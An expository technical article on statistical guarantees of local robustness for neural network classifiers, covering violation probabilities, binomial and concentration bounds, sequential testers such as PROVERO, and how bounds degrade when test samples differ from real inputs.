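# Statistical guarantees of local robustness from sampling, and whether the samples represent real inputs

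## Robustness balls, violation probabilities and real inputs

Statistical robustness testing measures how often a neural network gives a wrong answer when its input changes slightly. A tester makes many randomly altered copies of one input, runs the network on each and counts the errors. The tester then uses the count to calculate a statistical upper bound on the share of all such copies that the network would get wrong. The method suits tasks such as recognising road signs or reading medical scans, where inputs always carry some noise and it is often infeasible to prove that no small change can cause an error. The bound applies only to the kind of copies that the tester's random generator produces. If the inputs in real use are of another kind, the bound may be badly wrong for them, and a larger sample would not correct this.

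### One image and the ball around it

Most of this work concerns classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, represented as a long list of numbers, computes a score for each of a fixed set of classes, and outputs the class with the highest score. A perturbation is a list of the same length that is added to the input.

An adversarial example is an input that a classifier gets wrong even though it is very close to one the classifier gets right. The best-known one was made from a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) calculated whether raising or lowering each number in the photograph would increase the error of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, and then changed every number by the same tiny amount in that direction. People cannot see the difference, but GoogLeNet's answer changed from "panda" to "gibbon"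 (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, a 2019 review).

A robustness ball is the set of all inputs within a fixed distance (the radius) of one given input (the centre), and two measures of distance dominate the literature. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single number, so an L-infinity ball of radius r contains every image in which no number differs from the centre's by more than r. A common L-infinity radius is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness in an ordinary image file. The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two distances can differ greatly on large inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If all of them move by r, as in the panda picture, the L-infinity distance is still r, but the L2 distance is about 388 times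 r. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, acknowledges that neither distance models human perception perfectly, but both make explicit which changes count.

The definition of an error also matters. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) separates three definitions that other papers often leave implicit. The network's answer on the altered image may differ from its own answer on the original, from the true class of the original, or from the true class of the altered image. Users care about the last of these, but nobody has labelled the altered images. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses the centre's label for the whole ball, because pictures of different classes in image datasets lie so far apart that a ball of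 the usual size should contain only one true class. The same paper shows that the network's own answer is a poor reference, since a classifier that answers "dog" to every image is useless but never changes its answer.

### Two questions about the same ball

*When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) defines a network as locally robust if it assigns the true class of the centre to every input in the ball. This is worst-case robustness, so a single adversarial example in the ball refutes it. Formal verifiers are programs that try to prove or refute it.

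One can also measure robustness by the probability of an error when an input is drawn from a stated distribution inside the ball. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) defined this probability in terms of a property function and an input model in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, and researchers still use their definition.

The property function s(x) measures how badly the network does on input x, and a value of zero or more means failure. For a classifier, with zᵢ(x) as the score of class i and k as the correct class, it is

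s(x) = max over i ≠ k of [ zᵢ(x) − zₖ(x) ]

The value is negative while the correct class scores highest and reaches zero when another class ties with it. Webb and colleagues take k to be the class the network predicts at the centre, while Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, use the same integral with the true class. The property need not concern images. One example in the 2018 paper is a network that steers an unmanned aircraft away from another aircraft, where s encodes rules whose violation would lead to a collision.

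The input model p(x) is the perturbation distribution, which fixes how likely each altered input is. The simplest choice is uniform: every input in the ball is equally likely. The violation probability is then

I[p, s] = P( s(X) ≥ 0 ) = ∫ 1{ s(x) ≥ 0 } p(x) dx, with X drawn from p

The term 1{…} equals one where the network fails and zero elsewhere, so the integral is the probability that the network fails on an input drawn from p. One minus this probability is the probabilistic robustness. Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a network of realistic size, but we can estimate it by sampling inputs from p and calculating the share on which the network fails. The error of this estimate shrinks as the sample grows.

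Webb and colleagues are nearly right to equate an integral of exactly zero with a verifier's finding that no failure exists. With a continuous network and a uniform input model, any input on which a wrong class wins outright has neighbours on which that class also wins, so the integral is above zero, though it may be too small for sampling to detect. But if the input model gives some parts of the ball zero probability, the integral can be zero even when failures exist there, as Webb and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion.

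In practice the two questions have very different answers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, who first described adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), called them low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an input rarely finds. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, measured the gap for ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Within L-infinity balls of radius 8/255, the network correctly classified 99.30% of uniformly random copies of the images it had originally classified correctly. Under a ten-step gradient-based attack within the same balls, it stayed correct on only 6.33% of those images. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark of training methods, report a similar gap for their own normally trained ResNet-18, which scored 97.64%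 under uniform noise of radius 0.03 and 0% under the strongest attacks.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. Suppose that, near the centre of the ball, the score is linear and has a slope of +1 or −1 in each number. An attacker who moves every number by r in the harmful direction shifts the score by 3,072 times r. Uniform noise from the same ball typically shifts it by only about 32 times r, because most of the changes cancel. The attack therefore changes the score 96 times as much. Real networks are not linear, but this example shows how a ball can hold many adversarial examples while random draws almost never hit one.

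### From one ball to a failure rate in use

A ball concerns one image, and a user wants to know how often the system will fail over all the images it meets. Wang, Webb and Rainforth get there by averaging twice, first over the disturbances around each input and then over the inputs:

λ = ∫ v(c) q(c) dc, where v(c) = ∫ 1{ the network is wrong on x } p(x | c) dx

Here q(c) is the distribution of centres in real use, p(x | c) is the distribution of real disturbances around centre c, and v(c) is the violation probability at c. The failure rate λ is the average of v(c) over real centres. Together q and p make up the operational distribution, which is the distribution of inputs the system receives in use.

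Zhao, Huang and colleagues reach a similar formula from software reliability engineering, which has long worked with operational profiles (explicit descriptions of how people will use a program). They divide the input space into small cells, estimate the error rate in each cell, and weight it by the probability that the next input falls there. The input model inside a cell is the operational profile restricted to that cell, so on this view real use determines the noise and the tester cannot choose it freely.

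A tester, however, has neither q nor p, and usually substitutes a test set and a convenient noise generator, either of which can be unrepresentative. Suppose a nature reserve uses a classifier to sort pictures from an automatic camera (the figures are invented). In the test set, 90% of the pictures were taken by day. Under uniform noise, the violation probability is 0.1% for day pictures and 1% for night pictures, so the test gives an average of 0.19%. But the animals are active after dark, and 60% of the real pictures are taken at night. With centres in these proportions, the average is 0.64%. Real camera noise at night is also worse than the test's uniform noise and raises the violation probability for night pictures to 5%. The true failure rate is therefore 3.04%, sixteen times the test result. More samples from the same test set and noise generator would only make the estimate of 0.19%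 more precise.

Writing q′, v′ and λ′ for the tester's versions of the three quantities, the error splits exactly into two parts:

λ − λ′ = ∫ [ v(c) − v′(c) ] q(c) dc + ∫ v′(c) [ q(c) − q′(c) ] dc

The first integral comes from sampling the wrong disturbances and the second from sampling the wrong centres. In the reserve, the first contributes 2.40 percentage points and the second 0.45. The two can also have opposite signs and cancel, so a test result that matches the failure rate in use is weak evidence that either the disturbances or the centres are right.

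Unrepresentative centres are common. Zhao, Huang and colleagues assume in their worked example that the dataset is a random sample from real use, but warn that this may not hold, because people usually collect training data so that every class is well covered, however often it occurs in use. Formal verification has the same problem, since each proof covers only the ball around one centre. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) criticises VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verifiers, for assessing robustness on inputs picked at random from existing datasets.

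A realistic distribution of disturbances is even harder to specify. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that research on probabilistic robustness has always assumed a known perturbation distribution, usually uniform or Gaussian, and has left the assessor to justify the choice for each application, which they consider often infeasible. Real noise may also depend on the image. It can be stronger in dark regions, for example, and motion blur depends on how fast the object moves. Wang, Webb and Rainforth accept that an accurate model of the disturbances is typically unattainable, and ask only that the distribution give some probability to every disturbance of concern. That is sensible for training a network, which is much of what they use it for, but it is not enough for estimating a failure rate, which depends on how much probability each disturbance gets.

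The standard definition gives zero probability to everything outside the ball, but real disturbances can fall there. Suppose independent Gaussian noise is added to the 150,528 numbers of the larger image above, and the L-infinity ball has a radius of three standard deviations. In a typical noisy copy, about 400 of the numbers move further than that, and one is enough to put the copy outside the ball. Other disturbances do not look like noise. A slight turn of the camera, for example, leaves the scene recognisable but can change the pixels along sharp edges by far more than 8/255. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) tabulates fifteen lines of work, of which twelve use noise within a norm ball and only two use changes such as rotation and shifting. If a share u of real disturbed inputs falls outside the ball and nothing is known about the network there, a test inside the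 ball can at best show that the overall failure rate is no more than (1 − u) times the rate inside, plus u.

### Chance disturbance and attack

The guarantee an engineer needs depends on where the disturbances come from. Zhao links worst-case robustness to security and probabilistic robustness to safety and reliability. A reliability engineer faces sensor noise, vibration and weather, which are not chosen to make the network fail. Safety standards in this field set tolerable failure rates, for instance per demand on an emergency shutdown system, and a violation probability can help in calculating such a rate. For this engineer, a very rare adversarial example may be acceptable, and searching for it may waste effort. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) make this criticism of testing methods that ignore the operational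 profile, and propose searching for the adversarial examples that users are relatively likely to encounter.

Wang, Webb and Rainforth use a hypothetical medical case to show how the worst-case measure can mislead. Scanners differ between hospitals and add random noise. One network might be robust to every small change on 80% of scans but often wrong under ordinary noise on the other 20%. Another might withstand 95% of random disturbances overall but be fully robust on far fewer scans. They prefer the second network, which seems right for random noise.

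A security engineer would have little use for the 95%, because an attacker who can search the ball will target the failing inputs, however rare they are under uniform noise. Webb and colleagues say their measure may be the wrong one against an "explicit and effective adversary", where the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are. The integral can also describe such an attacker, by having them choose the perturbation distribution and put all the probability on one failing input. Wang, Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that the lowest probabilistic robustness over all possible distributions in the ball equals worst-case robustness. A weaker attacker who only tries random noise can be treated as a chance disturbance.

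Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, took the reliability view further and dropped the hand-picked centre. They regard local robustness as too strong where nobody is attacking, because it counts very unlikely inputs, and also as too weak, because it covers only centres that testers select ad hoc. Their alternative asks for robustness only on pairs of close inputs that are likely to occur in the world. With x and x′ both drawn from the real input distribution D, they require

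P( ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ K · ‖x′ − x‖, given that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r ) ≥ 1 − ε

When two real inputs lie within r of each other, the network's outputs should differ by at most K times the distance between the inputs, with a probability of at least 1 − ε. Both inputs come from D, so no separate noise model is needed. However, hardly any two photographs in an ordinary collection lie within a small radius of each other, so such pairs are hard to find in data. The algorithm that Mangal and colleagues propose takes D as a formula or a program. They expect that the true D will usually be unknown and suggest using a standard distribution instead, but how well it matches the true one remains an open question.

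## What a finite sample from a ball proves

In plain Monte Carlo, a tester draws n inputs independently from the perturbation distribution around one centre and counts the failures, k. Each draw fails with the same probability v, the violation probability at that centre, so k follows a binomial distribution regardless of the network's internal structure.

### When no draw fails

Suppose that all n draws pass. The chance of this is (1 − v)ⁿ, which shrinks as v grows. Pick a small error level δ, such as 0.01, and solve for the v at which the chance equals δ:

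(1 − v)ⁿ = δ, which gives v = 1 − δ^(1/n)

If all n draws pass, the tester can report with confidence 1 − δ that the violation probability v is at most 1 − δ^(1/n), because a network with a higher v would pass all n draws with probability below δ. The number of draws needed is very nearly ln(1/δ) divided by the bound, and ln(1/δ) is 4.605 at 99% confidence.

| Bound on v at 99% confidence | Draws, all passing | Time |
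|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4,603 | 14 seconds |
| One in a million | 4.6 million | 3.8 hours |
| One in a billion | 4.6 billion | 160 days |

The times assume 0.003 seconds per draw, the speed that *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) reports for large image classifiers. Raising confidence from 99% to 99.99% only doubles the number of draws, but tightening the bound tenfold takes ten times as many. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) avoids this growth with a splitting simulation. The computation it needs grows only with the logarithm of one over the critical probability (the violation probability below which the tester accepts the network).

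The same arithmetic gives the number of draws needed to find a failure. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates that 4,606 draws have a 99% chance of hitting a region that holds a thousandth of the probability at least once. (The small difference from 4,603 comes from an approximate formula.) The sample size also limits what even a perfect result can prove. In an example from Voráček (2024), *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, with 100 draws and 99.9% confidence, no network can get an upper bound on its failure probability below 6.7%.

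### When some draws fail

If k draws fail, the tester looks for the violation probability u at which k or fewer failures would have a chance of exactly δ:

Σ (i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · uⁱ · (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ

This u is the Clopper-Pearson upper bound. Software computes it as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. With k = 0 the equation reduces to the zero-failure bound. One failure in 4,603 draws raises the 99% bound from 0.001 to 0.0014, and five failures raise it to 0.0028. Proving a 99% bound of 0.001 takes about 6,640 draws if one failure is allowed, and about 20,100 if ten are. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies the Clopper-Pearson bound to the share of attacks that a language-model filter misses.

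The Clopper-Pearson bound is correct with a probability of at least 1 − δ for every sample size and every v. For this reason, *CORE-RL* (2026), on the reliability of learned control policies, prefers it to the textbook interval based on the normal distribution, which too often excludes the true value when v is near zero. After ten draws without a failure, for example, the textbook interval has zero width and contains only v = 0. The Clopper-Pearson bound still requires independent draws from one fixed distribution.

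It is also slightly too cautious, because n draws can produce only n + 1 different counts. Voráček removes this excess caution by adding a random number to the calculation, and proves that no other valid interval is tighter. But two testers with identical counts may then report different bounds, which would be awkward in a safety argument.

### Hoeffding and Chernoff bounds

Many papers use simpler inequalities instead. Write v̂ = k/n for the observed share of failures. For any margin a > 0, Hoeffding's inequality gives

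P( v̂ ≤ v − a ) ≤ exp( −2na² )

It assumes only that the draws are independent and that each result lies between 0 and 1. The Chernoff bound also uses the size of v:

P( v̂ ≤ v − a ) ≤ exp( −na² / (2v) )

Suppose again that no draw fails and the tester wants an upper bound of 0.001 on the violation probability at 99% confidence. The exact calculation needs 4,603 draws, the Chernoff bound 9,211 and Hoeffding's inequality about 2.3 million. Hoeffding's inequality needs so many because it allows for as much random variation as a violation probability of one half would cause. When the violation probability is near one half, it needs less than twice as many draws as a normal approximation. It is poorly suited to rare failures, but its simple form makes it easy to extend to more complicated sampling schemes.

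### Dimension and network size

These formulas don't depend on the number of pixels or the size of the network, because the only information they use from each draw is whether it passed or failed. If 4,603 draws all pass, the bound is 0.001 for both a small digit classifier and a network with 50 million units, though the time per draw differs.

The bound limits the total probability of the failing inputs but gives no information about where they are in the ball. Under a uniform distribution, as Tit and colleagues note, v is the share of the ball's volume that adversarial examples occupy, and in many dimensions nearly all of that volume lies close to the surface. In the 3,072-dimensional L-infinity ball around a CIFAR-10 image, a smaller ball with the same centre and 99% of the radius holds only 0.99³⁰⁷² of the volume, or about 4 parts in 100 trillion. A network that was wrong everywhere in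 the smaller ball and right only in the thin outer shell would pass any test of practical size with uniform noise. Real networks do not behave like this, but the count of passing draws alone cannot rule it out.

A tester might therefore want every point of the ball to have a sampled point nearby. In this example, placing one within half the radius of every point takes at least 2³⁰⁷² points, a number with 925 digits. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, prove a similar result about estimating the set of states that a moving system can reach. An estimate can miss very little probability and still be far from some reachable states. Under certain regularity conditions, the number of samples that is enough to guarantee an estimate within a given distance of the true set grows exponentially with the dimension, and no estimator based on independent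 samples can avoid this in the worst case. In their simulations of a robot arm, halving the error took about 12 times as many samples with four state dimensions and about 65 times as many with eight, based on the slopes they fitted. Choosing the samples adversarially reduced the error but did not remove the effect of dimension.

Srivastava considers a tester who chooses each input based on earlier answers. If the failing inputs are scattered without any pattern, every new input has the same small chance of hitting one, so choosing inputs this way doesn't help. This is a worst case, because the failing regions of real image classifiers have a pattern, which gradient-based attacks exploit.

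### Checking the results as they arrive

All the bounds so far assume that the tester fixed n before seeing any result. Suppose a tester who wants to prove that v is below 0.001 makes 4,603 draws and finds one failure. The tester continues to about 6,640 draws, where one failure would still be acceptable, finds a second failure and continues to 8,400. Each check alone has an error level of 1%, but a network with v just above 0.001 has about a 2% chance of passing at least one of the three. If v is exactly 0.001, a tester who kept extending the sample in this way would eventually get a pass.

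A fixed sample size is also wasteful. Voráček describes one run of 100,000 draws whose result was already clear after ten, and another in which 100,000 draws were not enough but the tester had already used up the permitted error.

The simplest repair is to share the error level among all the checks. If there are at most T checks and each uses δ/T, the chance that any of them goes wrong is at most δ. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses this argument to prove a version of Hoeffding's inequality that holds at every sample size up to T:

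v ≤ v̂ + √( ln(T/δ) / (2n) )

With δ = 0.01 and a million possible stopping points, a given margin takes four times as many draws as before. Checking less often reduces the number of extra draws. Voráček checks only when the number of draws reaches a power of two, 2ᵏ, and gives that check an error level of δ/(k(k+1)). These levels add up to δ even if the test never ends, and the margin is within a constant factor of the best possible.

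Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Concentration Inequalities for Sequential Decision Problems*, derived Hoeffding-like bounds for a sample size that depends on the results. Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022), in *PRoA*, apply them to image classifiers under rotation, blurring and colour changes. Their margin after n draws is

w(n) = √( [ 0.6 · ln( log₁.₁ n + 1 ) + ln(24/δ)/1.8 ] / n )

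The tester accepts the network once v̂ + w(n) is at most the permitted violation probability, rejects it once v̂ − w(n) is above that level, and otherwise keeps drawing. On ImageNet photographs, with a permitted level of 5% and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, it needed an average of about 2,400 to 9,950 draws per image, depending on the network and the kind of change. Strongly blurred images were often the quickest to test because most of them clearly failed.

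Because the method relies on Hoeffding's inequality, it needs more draws than necessary when failures are rare. With these settings, it needs about 6,900 draws to accept an image even if none fails, while an exact test with a fixed sample size would need 449.

### The PROVERO tester

Baluta and colleagues built PROVERO, a sequential tester that answers "Yes" or "No" instead of estimating v. The user sets a threshold θ, a tolerance η and an error level δ. PROVERO should answer "Yes" with probability at least 1 − δ if v is at most θ, and "No" with at least that probability if v is above θ + η. If v lies between these values, either answer is acceptable.

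The building block is a test that separates a low value θ₁ from a higher value θ₂. It makes

N = ( √(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂) )² / (θ₂ − θ₁)² · ln(1/δ′)

draws, where δ′ is its own error level, and compares the share of failures with a cut-off between the two values. The test is cheap when they are far apart, so PROVERO tries wide intervals first:

1. It tests the interval from 0 to θ. A low share of failures ends the run with "Yes".
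2. It tests the interval from θ + η to 1. A high share ends the run with "No".
3. If neither test settles the matter, it halves both intervals, keeping the ends nearest the threshold, and repeats the two steps. It skips an interval once its width is η or less.
4. When it has used up both intervals, it tests θ against θ + η directly and returns that answer.

The number of tests has a known maximum, about 13 for θ = η = 0.001, and PROVERO divides δ equally among them. With θ = 0.1, η = 0.001, δ = 0.01 and a true v of 0.3, it returns "No" after 4,246 draws. The fixed-sample method that Baluta and colleagues use for comparison needs over 55 million draws.

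The PROVERO evaluation covered 33 networks for handwritten digits and five ImageNet classifiers with roughly 15 to 50 million hidden units, for a total of 36,971 cases. PROVERO reached an answer in more than 95% of the digit cases within 600 seconds per image, and in more than 98% of the ImageNet cases within 2,000 seconds per image. The digit networks required an average of 80,424 samples at θ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001, 687 times fewer than the comparison method. Three of the ImageNet networks required averages of about 645,000 to 745,000 samples at θ = η = 0.001.

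Another experiment measured the largest radius at which PROVERO still returns "Yes". Across the images given to each network, this radius generally correlated strongly with the smallest change that a gradient-based attack needed (0.86 on average, but only 0.58 for Inception-v3). The failure rate under random noise can therefore help rank images by how easy they are to attack, though it does not identify the nearest adversarial example.

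The savings are smaller against a better baseline. Hoeffding's inequality alone would reduce the 55 million draws to 9.2 million. For the digit networks, an exact binomial test that uses one fixed sample of 10,600 draws and answers "Yes" for up to four failures meets both of PROVERO's guarantees with about an eighth of the draws PROVERO uses on average. Because of the tolerance η, a "Yes" rules out only values above θ + η. At θ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001, it proves a bound of 0.0011, eleven times the nominal threshold.

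The published proof also contains an error. It uses a Chernoff bound for unexpectedly high failure counts that holds only if the margin is no larger than v, and PROVERO's early tests for "No" violate this condition. At θ = η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the first of these tests draws about 16 samples and returns "No" after a single failure. A network with v = 0.001 should get a wrong "No" at most 1% of the time, but this test alone produces one 1.6% of the time. The "Yes" answers depend on the bound for low counts, which is valid, so PROVERO rejects somewhat too many networks but its certificates remain valid.

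### From one ball to many

A tester with M centres can bound v at each of them. At a 99% confidence level, up to 100 of 10,000 such bounds could be wrong on average. The Bonferroni correction gives each bound an error level of δ/M, so that all of them hold together with 99% confidence. The number of draws grows only logarithmically as the error level shrinks, so with 10,000 balls, each ball needs three times as many draws, about 13,800 for a bound of 0.001. *Certified Circuits* (2026), which certifies parts of a network's internal structure, corrects for 3,840 simultaneous decisions with about twice as many samples.

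Many more draws are needed if a single input must satisfy many bounds at once, because the permitted share of failures must then also be divided among the bounds. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) combines sampled bounds in this way. For a total failure share of 0.001 at 99% confidence, its formula gives 4,603 draws for one bound and 92 million for 100 bounds.

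Corrected bounds cover only the M balls in the test. Zhang and colleagues certified 57.8% of 500 ImageNet images against rotation for one network, each with 99.99% confidence that v was below 5%. The error levels add up to at most 5%, so all the certificates hold together with at least 95% confidence. A claim about other ImageNet images must also allow for the choice of these 500. If they are a random sample, Hoeffding's inequality with a further 5% error level lowers the certified share to 52%, with 90% overall confidence.

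The tester can instead pool trials across centres, drawing a new centre at random for each trial, perturbing it once and recording whether the network fails. The trials are independent, so the same binomial bounds apply to the average violation probability over centres. Zhao calls one minus this average "total statistical robustness". If 4,603 such trials all pass, the average is at most 0.001 at 99% confidence for the population from which the tester drew the centres, though one centre in a thousand could still fail every time.

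The calculation is invalid if the tester reuses centres, because the trials are then not independent samples of the average failure rate. Suppose a tester makes 10,000 draws around each of 100 random images and sees no failure. Treating these as a million independent trials gives a bound on the average failure rate of about 5 in a million. But if the network either always or never fails around a given image, the tester has only 100 independent results, which give a bound of 4.5%.

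### The confidence level and the remaining risk

A 99% confidence level means that if the tester repeated the whole test many times with new draws, at least 99% of the resulting bounds would be correct. A particular bound does not necessarily have a 99% chance of being correct, because that also depends on which networks people submit for testing. Suppose that a laboratory tests 1,000 networks, of which ten never fail and 990 have violation probabilities just above 0.001. It accepts a network if 4,603 draws all pass. The ten good networks pass, and so do about ten of the others by luck, which is the 1% error rate that the test allows. About half of the accepted networks therefore have violation probabilities above 0.001.

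Tit and colleagues make a related calculation for a tester who can put a prior probability on v. With critical probability v꜀, the chance of certifying a network that has failures somewhere in the ball is at most

δ + (1 − δ) · P( 0 < v < v꜀ )

Raising the confidence level reduces only the first term. The second term covers networks that fail too rarely for the test to reject them, and it shrinks only if the tester lowers v꜀ and draws more samples.

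No finite number of draws brings the bound to zero, since 1 − δ^(1/n) is positive for every n. A violation probability below the bound can still correspond to a vast number of misclassified inputs. In an ordinary image file format, a CIFAR-10 image has about 10³⁷⁸⁰ altered versions within 8/255 of it, if none of its values is close to the minimum or maximum. A violation probability of one in a billion under uniform sampling would mean that about 10³⁷⁷¹ of them are misclassified.

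## How a bound changes when real inputs differ from the samples

The binomial bounds hold for the distribution from which the tester drew the samples. To apply one to real use, the tester has to know something about how that distribution differs from the distribution of real inputs. Let T be the distribution of inputs in the test, U the distribution in real use, and A the set of inputs on which the network fails. The test gives an upper bound on T(A), the probability of failure in the test, while the user needs one on U(A). T and U can describe either the disturbances in a single ball or the whole process of picking a centre and disturbing it.

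### Total variation distance

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of inputs:

TV(T, U) = max over all sets B of | T(B) − U(B) |

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same input. Since A is one of the sets B,

U(A) ≤ T(A) + TV(T, U)

Suppose a test shows that T(A) is at most one in a million, and the distance between the test distribution and the real one is 0.01. The probability of failure in real use is then at most 0.010001. The test needed 4.6 million draws without a failure, but 460 would have given a bound of 0.02, so almost all of the draws served only to halve the bound.

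The distance alone cannot give a tighter bound. If 99% of real inputs follow T and the other 1% all come from the failing set, the distance is at most 0.01 and the network fails at least 1% of the time. When both the centres and the disturbances are unrepresentative, the overall distance is at most the distance between the centres plus the largest distance between the disturbances.

### Density ratios

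A tester may instead be able to argue that no kind of input is much more common in use than in the test. If U(B) ≤ M · T(B) for every set B, then

U(A) ≤ M · T(A)

With M = 10, a bound of one in a million becomes one in 100,000, which is still useful. The tester needs M times as many draws to make up for the mismatch, since n draws from T count for only n/M draws from U.

Software engineers use this bound for systems that face a few distinct kinds of demand. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, derive it for nuclear protection systems, which must shut down a reactor when certain events occur. If class i makes up a share pᵢ of the demands in use, and nᵢ tests of that class all passed, the failure probability at confidence 1 − α is at most

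max over i of ( pᵢ / nᵢ ) · ln(1/α)

Their example has 3,000 passing tests in five classes, one of which has only six tests. If the test proportions match real use, the 95% bound on the failure probability is 0.001. If the rare class makes up 10.2% of real inputs instead of 0.2%, the bound grows by a factor of 51. An exact calculation gives a factor of 40, because six passing tests limit the failure probability in that class to 39%. Adding 300 tests of the rare class keeps the bound at about 0.0023 even if the share of any one class is up to ten percentage points higher than expected. Adding 300 tests to every class keeps it at 0.001 under the same shift.

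The formula assumes that the tests within a class resemble the real demands in that class. This is a strong assumption for images, because small differences in the noise multiply across pixels. Suppose the test adds independent uniform noise to 3,072 numbers, and the real noise is the same except that its range is 1% narrower. Then M is 1/0.99³⁰⁷², or about 26 trillion, and the total variation distance is almost exactly 1. If the real range is 1% wider, or real disturbances fall outside the ball for any other reason, there is no finite M, because some real inputs never occur in the test.

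M depends on the single worst place in the input space, which may be one that real inputs hardly ever reach. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, derive bounds that use an average instead. Let w(x) be the density of U at x divided by the density of T. For any α above 1, their result gives

U(A) ≤ ( E[ w(X)^α ] )^(1/α) · T(A)^(1 − 1/α), with X drawn from T

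The tester can choose the α that gives the lowest bound. As α grows, the right-hand side approaches M · T(A).

If a test uses independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and in use every pixel is also brighter by a fixed amount, then no finite M exists, because the ratio of the two Gaussian densities has no upper limit. But if T(A) is one in a million and the brightness shift is σ/55, the averaged bound on the failure probability in use is 0.00012. The worst network with the same T(A) would fail with probability 0.000087, so the bound is close to the best possible.

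Dupuis and colleagues also show that the bound is useful only if the Kullback–Leibler divergence of U from T, which is the average of ln w over real inputs, is smaller than −ln T(A). This limit is 13.8 when T(A) is one in a million. The brightness shift reaches it at 9.5% of σ per pixel. At that shift, a network can fail once in a million tests and 69% of the time in use.

### Importance weighting

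If the tester knows w(x) at every sampled input, the failures can be reweighted instead of bounded:

estimate of U(A) = (1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · 1{ the network fails on xᵢ }

On average this equals U(A), as long as T gives some probability to every failing input that can occur in use. In the nature reserve from the first section, night pictures made up 10% of the test set and 60% of real pictures. Each failure at night therefore gets a weight of 6 and each failure by day a weight of 0.44, which corrects the average from 0.19% to 0.64%. The weights don't correct for the noise in real night pictures, which was worse than in the test.

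Weighting is more useful for centres than for disturbances, because someone who can write down the density of the real noise can usually sample from it directly, while the centres often come from a fixed collection of labelled images. If no draw fails, the weighted estimate is zero, and the tester again has to use a bound that depends on M.

A few inputs with very large weights can also dominate the estimate. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that, in a fairly general setting, an accurate estimate requires about exp(D) samples, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of U from T. A much smaller sample usually misses the inputs that matter most. For Gaussian noise on 3,072 pixels, a brightness shift of 0.1σ in every pixel requires about 4.7 million samples, and a shift of 0.2σ requires about 5 × 10²⁶.

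An older criterion requires more samples. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) guarantees accuracy when the number of samples is much larger than the average squared weight, which is 22 trillion for the shift of 0.1σ. As *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains, squaring gives too much influence to rare, very large weights, and the average squared weight can be infinite even when the divergence is finite. The 2026 paper applies the exp(D) threshold to rare events, where the target is the distribution of real inputs on which the event happens. If T and U are identical and the failure probability is v, then D is ln(1/v) and the threshold is 1/v samples, as in plain Monte Carlo.

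### Worst cases over a set of distributions

A distributionally robust bound is the highest failure rate over all distributions in a stated set around T. The bounds from total variation and from M are simple examples. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use the Hellinger distance h, defined from the two densities t and u by

h² = ½ ∫ ( √t(x) − √u(x) )² dx

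With v = T(A), they show that

U(A) ≤ v + 2h(1 − h²) · √(2 − h²) · √( v(1 − v) ) + h²(2 − h²)(1 − 2v)

as long as h² is at most 1 − √v. If v is one in a million and h is 0.01, the bound is 0.00023. The total variation distance could be as large as 0.014 in that case, which would give a bound of 1.4%. To keep the failure rate within ten times the test result, h must be below about 0.0015.

The method needs no access to the network's internals, and Weber and colleagues ran it on a large ImageNet classifier. However, the user has to supply h, and Weber and colleagues describe estimating it from data as largely an open problem.

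The nature reserve example shows how much the choice of bound matters. The test and real use have the same noise and differ only in the share of night pictures, and the true failure rate is 0.64%.

| What the tester uses | Value | Resulting failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.5 | At most 50.2% |
| Hellinger distance | 0.39 | At most 33% |
| Largest density ratio | 6 | At most 1.14% |
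| Separate weights for day and night | 0.44 and 6 | 0.64% |

The two distances give poor results because they allow for changes much worse than an increase in night-time pictures, such as a third of all pictures coming from the failing set.

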